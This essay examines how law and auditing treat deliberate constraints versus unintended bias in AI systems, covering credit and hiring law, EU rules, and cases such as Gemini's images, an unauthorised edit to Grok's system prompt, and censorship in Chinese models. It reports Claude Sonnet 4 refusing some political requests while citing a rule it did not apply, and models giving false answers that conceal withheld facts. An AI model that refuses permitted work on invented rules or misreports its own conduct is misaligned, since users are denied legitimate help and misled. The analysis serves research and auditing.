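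Critics of the rule pointed out that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans doesn't mention results either, yet the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to it. The CFPB answered that the same section exempts property appraisers, that this exemption would be pointless unless disparate-impact claims existed, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but the CFPB has to use it to explain away a Supreme Court ruling on very similar words. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact, although the Supreme Court later vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed that ECOA covers it without deciding the question.

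The CFPB also worries that lenders will take race into account to avoid being sued. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's complaint that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". Opponents replied that the CFPB's proposal gave no example of a lender doing this, and that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB responded that Congress had made that choice, and that liability for unintended effects could discourage lenders from using AI to expand credit.

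Under the new commentary, neutral criteria remain illegal if someone designed or applied them as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. This covers a lender who picks postcodes to exclude Black applicants, but apparently not one whose model learned the same pattern by itself, as the imaginary insurer's model inferred sex from sports cars. The word "advantaging" also creates a risk for designers who try to help a disadvantaged group. A lender that adds a variable because it will raise approvals for Black applicants could be accused of using an intentional proxy.

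The same rule restricted "special purpose credit programs", the closest thing credit law had to a lawful group threshold. ECOA exempts these programmes, which serve people who would otherwise be unlikely to get credit. For-profit lenders could previously limit such a programme to applicants of a particular race or sex. They now can't use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, though this particular ban doesn't cover programmes that nonprofits run or that other laws authorise. In June 2026, the CFPB also withdrew its guidance on these programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

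The National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued on 29 October to overturn the CFPB's rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law.

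### States that go the other way

Lenders still have to consider disparate impact even if the CFPB's rule survives, because the Fair Housing Act applies to home loans and many lenders also have to follow state law. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing, employment and other areas.

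New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, which state officials say covers automated decision-making tools in lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. The association objects that a person could challenge a lender with national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and wouldn't have to show that the gap between groups was large or statistically meaningful (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In housing and lending, the business would also have to prove that no less discriminatory method was available.

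The association argues that the surest way to avoid liability under this rule is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. But a lender can instead drop or replace a neutral requirement, such as a minimum income, that excludes many people and predicts little about repayment. Once every remaining input is a good predictor, the lender no longer has this option, and the conflict the association describes becomes real. No judge had ruled on these arguments when Romero described the suit.

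### Test scores and the New Haven firefighters

Employment law is more explicit about adjusting scores by group. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported applicants' results on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. A Black applicant who scored higher than half of the Black test-takers got the same reported score as a white applicant who scored higher than half of the white test-takers, even if their raw scores differed.

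The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban on different cutoff scores rules out setting a separate threshold for each group. A model that scores job applicants plausibly counts as an employment-related test, although Congress was thinking of written examinations. The same Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so Congress made employers responsible for unequal results while banning the simplest way to correct them.

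*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned what else an employer may do about unequal results. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. No Black candidate scored high enough on either the lieutenant or the captain exam for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters sued.

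The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Unequal pass rates alone were not enough, since the examinations might have been job-related. The majority added that, before giving a test, an employer may still consider how to design it to give everyone a fair chance.

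For a machine learning model, that distinction suggests that comparing several models for disparate impact before choosing one is safer than replacing a model after applicants have seen their results. The distinction is less clear for software than for an examination, because an employer may retrain a model every month. Each new version is both a correction of the last one's results and a new design for the next applicants.

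### Three designs under US law

The table applies these rules to three of the designs from earlier sections. It leaves out the Fair Housing Act and state law.

| Design | Consumer lending under ECOA | Hiring under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out race or sex | Lawful under the 2026 rule, unless someone chose proxies on purpose | Not disparate treatment, but workers can claim disparate impact |
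| Set a threshold for each race or sex | Forbidden, apart from a few special programmes | Forbidden for employment-related tests |
| Train with the attribute, then average it out | Doubtful | Unsettled |

Averaging is the hardest case. The final formula doesn't contain the attribute, so a lender could argue that it treats nobody differently because of race or sex. However, the lender used the attribute as a variable when training the model, and Regulation B's commentary forbids using it as one. Averaging also leaves some people, like the insurer's customers without sports cars, worse off than leaving out the attribute would, and someone in the equivalent position at a bank might sue. A credit card company generally can't even ask applicants for the data it would need for averaging.

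Yang and Dobbie, who tested averaging on New York court cases, argue that it satisfies the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments. They challenge the common legal view that any use of race in an algorithm is unconstitutional. In their view, averaging uses race only to stop it from affecting anyone's score, even through proxies. Their argument does not automatically apply to private lenders, which must follow the more specific wording of Regulation B.

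In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the law professor Pauline Kim argues more broadly that lawyers shouldn't assume that every use of race in building a model discriminates against white people and needs a special justification. A designer might use data on race to check for errors or to collect better training data, for example, without giving anyone an advantage because of race. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) relies instead on the law on affirmative action, which Bent argued left room for race-aware design.

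Joshua Kroll and colleagues warned in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that correcting an algorithm's results afterwards could raise the same legal problem as New Haven's decision to discard its examination results. They recommended building nondiscrimination into the design instead. The CFPB goes further in its 2026 rule, treating even the analyses lenders run to avoid disparate impact as a constitutional concern.

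Bent's argument has probably weakened the most since these works appeared. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions*, which makes any defence based on affirmative action harder to sustain. Kim's argument depends less on affirmative action, because Kim holds that some uses of race are not preferences at all. But it gives much less support to group thresholds, which treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group.

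### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The attributes covered depend on the area of life. For instance, EU law forbids discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, but its ban on racial discrimination also covers goods and services.

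An employer or lender can justify indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination is lawful only under specific exceptions. The *Test-Achats* ruling removed the exception that had let insurers set prices by sex. A group threshold would therefore usually be direct discrimination unless it qualified as positive action, which EU law permits within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in departments where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions for individual men. An automated threshold without such exceptions looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

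The General Data Protection Regulation makes some checks for bias difficult because it restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European bank can test its model for sex bias more easily than for racial bias.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many models for hiring and for scoring people's credit, to examine training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against them. As an exception to the usual restrictions, they may process special categories of personal data for this purpose if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. They must limit access to the sensitive data, not share it with other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they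 have corrected the bias.

Some designs can meet these conditions much more easily than others. A company that averages out an attribute could delete the data after training. A company that uses group thresholds would have to keep collecting the data from new applicants, which the exception does not seem to cover. Permission to process the data does not permit discrimination, so a correction that the AI Act's data rules allow might still break equality law.

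The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, amended this exception. The European Commission had proposed extending it to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them as well as those that build them. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Equality law applies in the meantime.

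Ceccon and colleagues complain that the AI Act requires efforts to detect and mitigate bias but does not define any method for doing so. This gives companies flexibility, but they may not know how much checking is enough to comply.

### Rules for what language models produce

Other rules apply to the text and images a model produces instead of its decisions about people. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. Their output should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it should be ideologically neutral. The order gives the example of an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which is similar to Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers.

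The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can therefore comply partly through disclosure, such as by publishing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The order also tells officials to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable.

The White House budget office issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the vendor trained and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles. For some purchases, an agency may also ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests and changes another company has made to the model. These requirements leave open what counts as a neutral answer. The order calls diversity,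 equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, and a developer who disagrees would see that judgment as partisan too. The order also doesn't prevent a company from selling a model with undisclosed constraints to buyers other than the federal government.

China's interim measures for generative AI services offered to the public, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that undermines state power or national unity. Providers must also prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other attributes when they choose training data and design their models. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report it to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.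 Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

A Chinese technical document from 2024 turned the content rules into tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the document, a provider must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and two sets of at least 500 test questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first set and no more than 5% of those in the second. The second set has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

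## How a deliberate constraint differs from an unintended bias

A user sees a refusal whether or not the chatbot's developer intended it. A Chinese chatbot may refuse to discuss Taiwan's independence because its developer added a rule against it. Another chatbot may refuse because its training data led it to treat the subject as dangerous, although nobody planned that.

A deliberate constraint normally has an author, a named standard that it enforces, a trade-off that someone considered in advance, and a way to turn it off. Arkin's governor has all four. His group wrote the rules, each rule includes a record of its origin, the expected downside is a missed attack, and an operator can turn individual rules off. An unintended bias has no such record, so somebody has to discover it. Nobody designed the toxicity classifiers to flag African American English, and the pattern became known only because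 Sap and colleagues measured it.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can look for each of these features in a company's documents and then test whether the system behaves as the documents describe:

| Question | In the documents | In test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on it? | A change log or a signed approval | Whether the behaviour began with that change |
| Which rule does it serve? | A statute, contract or written policy | Whether the effect stays within what the rule covers |
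| What did the designer expect it to cost? | Test results from before release | The difference in errors with the constraint on and off |
| Who can switch it off? | Settings and access rights | Whether switching it off removes the effect |

Suppose an image service has an instruction to vary the ethnicity of people in generic pictures. An auditor runs 1,000 prompts with the instruction on and again with it off. 600 of the prompts are generic, such as "a football player", and 400 name a particular group or historical setting. The instruction changes who appears in 480 of the generic pictures, which is its intended effect, and in 60 of the specific ones, which is a side effect. Image models are partly random, so the auditor should also run the prompts twice with the instruction off. If 20 of the 400 specific pictures differ between those two runs, the instruction probably accounts for only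 about 40 of the 60 changes.

If nearly all the generic football players in the runs without the instruction are white, the underlying model is itself biased, and the instruction may exist to offset that bias.

This comparison works well for a filter or a governor. It is much harder for a norm that a developer has trained into a model's weights, because there may be no version of the model that differs only in that norm. The developer could test an earlier version, but later training will usually have changed many other things too. Being unable to turn a bias off separately is therefore weak evidence that it was unintended.

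Evidence that someone intended an effect doesn't settle whether the effect is acceptable:

| | Acceptable | Objectionable |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A regulator stops a weapon from firing near a protected site | A lender picks postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants |
| Unintended | A car trained only in Pittsburgh drives only in Pittsburgh | A filter blocks harmless messages in a minority dialect |

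The Pittsburgh car is biased relative to the rest of the United States, but nobody is worse off as long as it stays in the city. An opponent of autonomous weapons would object to the weapon, but probably not to that particular rule.

### Masking

The lender in the table is doing what *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) calls masking, which is intentional discrimination hidden behind neutral variables. The lender conceals both its purpose and its role in the discrimination.

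Suppose an employer wants to hire fewer women without saying so. Of 500 male and 500 female applicants, 10% of the men and 40% of the women have taken a long career break. The employer rejects everyone with a break, which leaves 450 men and 300 women. A second employer has no wish to exclude women and trains a model to predict who will leave the job within two years. The model learns the same rule from old records. The two employers reject the same people, so nobody can tell from the outputs alone which employer meant to exclude women.

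In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination to include both deliberate and unintended cases. A neutral practice qualifies if it is useful to the firm at least partly because it burdens one group more than others. Firms used to do this on purpose, for example with postcodes. A firm can also do it unwittingly when group membership predicts something the firm has a legitimate interest in.

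The second employer can check for this by looking at men and women separately. If career breaks predict leaving within each group, they provide information beyond a person's sex. If they predict it in neither group, they help the model only by indicating who is a woman.

That check can expose a proxy but not the employer's motive for using it. To investigate the motive, an auditor could look at which alternatives the employer considered. An employer who only wants low turnover should be willing to use a different variable that predicts it equally well and excludes fewer women, while one who wants to exclude women has a reason to refuse or to look for another proxy. A refusal is evidence of that motive but doesn't prove it, since changing the model might be expensive.

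*Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* describes masking as a case in which data mining is merely a tool for people who already want to discriminate. Barocas and Selbst think algorithmic discrimination is almost always unintentional, which makes its source unusually hard to identify or to explain to a court. If they are right, masking is rare, but the few people who do it can plausibly claim that the discrimination was unintentional.

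### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini episode began with a deliberate adjustment. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had launched the image feature, built on a model called Imagen 2, three weeks earlier. It had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, including violent or sexual images and pictures of real people. It also wanted requests for football players or a person walking a dog to produce a range of people, because Gemini's users live all over the world.

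Raghavan names two failures. The tuning didn't account for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, such as those set in a particular historical context. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google responded by pausing the generation of all images of people.

Google made the adjustment deliberately, but it did not intend or foresee the effects outside the cases the adjustment was meant for. Testing might have caught this before the launch, since historical scenes are an obvious request for an image generator. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a note to staff in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the errors "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and testing.

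Google also acknowledged the purpose of the tuning, so critics can dispute that purpose, which they can't do with an unintended bias because it has none. Critics who accept the purpose can still object to how Google carried it out.

### An edit to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a user who asked about a picture of a dog and got a long reply about killings of white farmers. Two days later, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's policies.

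Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the company did not explain how. A short edit was enough to change Grok's behaviour, as it was for the robot in the shell game.

If xAI's account is true, one person made the change deliberately and against the company's wishes. An auditor therefore has to ask who made a change and whether they had the authority to make it. The edit may also have had unintended effects. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that a general instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" may have carried over to that subject, but xAI did not confirm a connection.

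xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on changes and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. Publishing prompts helps only if they are complete and account for the behaviour. In February 2025, an earlier change had shielded Musk and Donald Trump from answers that named them as leading sources of misinformation. xAI blamed that one on a former OpenAI employee and reversed it, but Grok's answers stayed softer, which suggests that something other than the prompt was also affecting them. In July, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies partly on a sentence in the prompt. The software developer Simon Willison found that the sentence was missing from the published history.

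Other companies disclosed less at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not publishing the system prompts of their frontier systems.

### Political refusals in models from China

Chinese law states the standard that models must meet, and providers of public generative AI services have to register with the regulator. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The resulting constraints are deliberate, but showing that they caused a particular refusal takes some work.

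In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models scored on this measure. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

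Pan and Xu considered whether such differences could have arisen without any intent to censor. If censored Chinese training data were the cause, asking in English should remove most of the gap, but refusals fell by much less than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Weaker technology or different customers should also produce a gap on harmless questions, yet the gap was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive ones. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023, though its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. These comparisons make deliberate censorship the most likely main cause, but Pan and Xu caution that the evidence does not establish that the regulations caused the refusals.

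Newer models still show the pattern. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked models in English to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial facts and on 50 well-supported claims that are critical of China. An example of the latter is that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. The table gives the share of responses that kept the claim intact:

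| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 (China) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (US) | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 (US) | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 shows that a Chinese model doesn't have to avoid these claims, at least in English. GPT-5.6 Sol isn't subject to Chinese rules and still dropped by 18 points, so a modest drop alone is poor evidence of censorship. The drops for the DeepSeek models and Kimi K3 were at least three times as large.

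Kimi K3's refusals also came from both a content filter and the model itself. Its developer, Moonshot, used the filter to block 55 of the 200 China-critical requests before the model could answer, which accounts for a little over a third of the failures. Such a filter is about as clear a sign of intention as an outsider can get. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar one in DeepSeek's API, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

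A refusal that the model itself writes is more ambiguous. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some replies count as refusals only because the model doesn't recognise the politician in question.

Language can also affect the result. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the US standards agency NIST, found that this earlier Moonshot model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Averaging over many subjects can hide the pattern. In mid-2025, DeepSeek refused fewer than 3% of the prompts in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), but the refusals were concentrated on topics sensitive in China.

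These constraints have an author, a legal basis and in some cases a visible filter, and many people outside China still reject them. They object to the norm itself because it protects a government from criticism, and international human rights law supports that objection. Concealment is another reason to object, since a person who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist may never suspect that anyone has withheld the truth. Even someone who accepts the norm might object to its side effects. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

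The constraints don't always carry over to models that other developers build from Chinese ones. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs, acknowledged the evidence.

### Similar refusals without a known author

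Models from other countries can also refuse to criticise repressive governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models in March 2026. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places that allow such criticism and 34% about places that punish it. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied, and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters.

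Some refusals cited rules that apparently didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and one reply included the claim that it treated "any political figure, regardless of country" the same way. It wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A model's explanation of its refusal is therefore no substitute for the developer's documents. The Oversight Board says its tests cannot determine whether the difference comes from training data, deliberate restrictions or both.

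Training data can also carry someone else's intention into a model. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in a public training dataset matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then trained an open model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. When human raters compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons.

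The Chinese state meant its media to be favourable, but a foreign developer who collected the text from the internet may have had no such aim. In that case, the slant is deliberate propaganda at its source but an unintended bias in the model. An auditor could not find out who chose the slant by asking the developer, and would have to trace the data instead.

### Who controls the constraint

A buyer may object to a supplier's power to constrain a model even if the constraints are public. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. After Anthropic refused to relax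 its terms, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision two to one in September. According to Press Rundown, the majority found that the Pentagon had enough reason to regard Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk. Anthropic's restrictions had a known author and a stated purpose. But a supplier that can change a model could in principle add a constraint that the buyer never agreed to, and reading the contract would not rule that out.

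In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found a separate designation of Anthropic unlawful. The company has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case.

### Whether there is a neutral algorithm to deviate from

Danks and London describe an ethical governor as making a weapon depart from what a "neutral algorithm" might have done. Johnson disputes that such an algorithm exists. Every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, and Johnson argues that values help determine which one a designer builds in. Fazelpour and Danks find similar choices throughout a model's development, starting with what it should predict. In their example, a university has to decide what counts as student success, which could mean good grades or simply graduating.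 On this view, the unconstrained model also reflects someone's values, and calling it neutral hides them.

The objection is correct, but it weakens the distinction less than it might seem to. An auditor can compare a system with its filter on and off without either version being neutral, as long as both are clearly described. Danks and London seem to be aware of the problem, since they speak of a neutral learning algorithm "in whatever sense of that term one wants".

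The choice of reference point still affects who has to justify what. In the earlier loan example, switching from one threshold for everyone to equal opportunity loses the bank €1,150, while switching the other way cuts approvals in group B from 49 to 20. Both descriptions compare the same two policies, but in each, the policy the bank switches to looks like an intervention that causes a loss.

When a sensitive attribute is informative, both using it and ignoring it introduce a bias, and Danks and London add that the meaning of "unbiased" then becomes unclear. The designer has to choose between standards, and a deliberate constraint records that choice. A designer who adds no constraint also chooses a standard, perhaps without noticing.

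A bias may be justified even when it departs from a moral standard. Suppose self-driving cars would save many lives, but people would trust them only if they put their passengers' safety first. Favouring passengers is a bias by the standard that all lives count equally. Danks and London suggest that designers might nevertheless be obliged to accept it if it were the only way to get people to adopt the safer cars.

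### Gender as a stand-in for something else

The choice is harder when a sensitive attribute stands in for an acceptable one, as in Danks and London's puzzle about the trait T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees with T perform at 80 points and those without it at 60. If 60% of women and 30% of men have T, a model that uses gender in place of T predicts 72 for every woman and 66 for every man. It therefore ranks a man with T, who would perform at 80, below a woman without T, who would perform at 60.

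He can fairly complain that the employer is judging him by other men. The employer could answer that it would judge him by other people in any case, because if men and women apply in equal numbers, a model without gender predicts 69 for everyone, which also underrates him. His complaint must therefore be that judging him by the average for his sex is worse than judging him by the average for all applicants. There are good reasons to think so, including the history of employers using such averages to exclude women. But here the model would favour women, and people may disagree about how much that history counts in the man's case.

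The employer's motive distinguishes this from masking, because the employer would drop gender as soon as it could measure T. An auditor can check this, since an employer that has never tried to measure T, or that keeps using gender after a test for T becomes available, can't credibly claim that gender is only a stand-in. The kidney formula raised a similar question, and a second blood test made race largely unnecessary in that case.

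### What changes once someone knows

An unintended bias is no longer unintended in the same sense once someone reports it. The insurer that left sex out of its model learns from an audit that women with sports cars pay €48 more than they cost. If it keeps the model, whoever approves that decision is knowingly choosing to overcharge them.

Keeping the model might still be defensible, because averaging out sex would reduce the overcharge for women with sports cars to €30 but raise it for other women from €18 to €30. The insurer could reasonably prefer either result, but it could no longer defend its prices by saying that nobody chose them.

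The principle of double effect could excuse the overcharge as a proportionate side effect. Arkin adopted the stricter standard of double intention for his governor. Under that standard, an owner who learns of a bias and does nothing is at fault if a reasonable remedy exists, even though the owner never wanted the bias.

A woman who is overcharged for insurance pays the same amount whether or not the insurer intended it, but the remedy may differ. An insurer that regrets the overcharge may only need a better model, whereas one that wanted to drive women away would probably respond to a ban on one proxy by finding another. Intention is therefore more useful for deciding how much to blame a company, and how closely a regulator should watch it, than for deciding whether it should correct its prices.

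Making liability depend entirely on intention also gives companies a reason not to test their models. A company that measures its model's effects may produce evidence that it knew about them, while one that never looks can keep calling them accidental. A duty to test removes that advantage, because a company that skipped the tests can't use its ignorance as an excuse.
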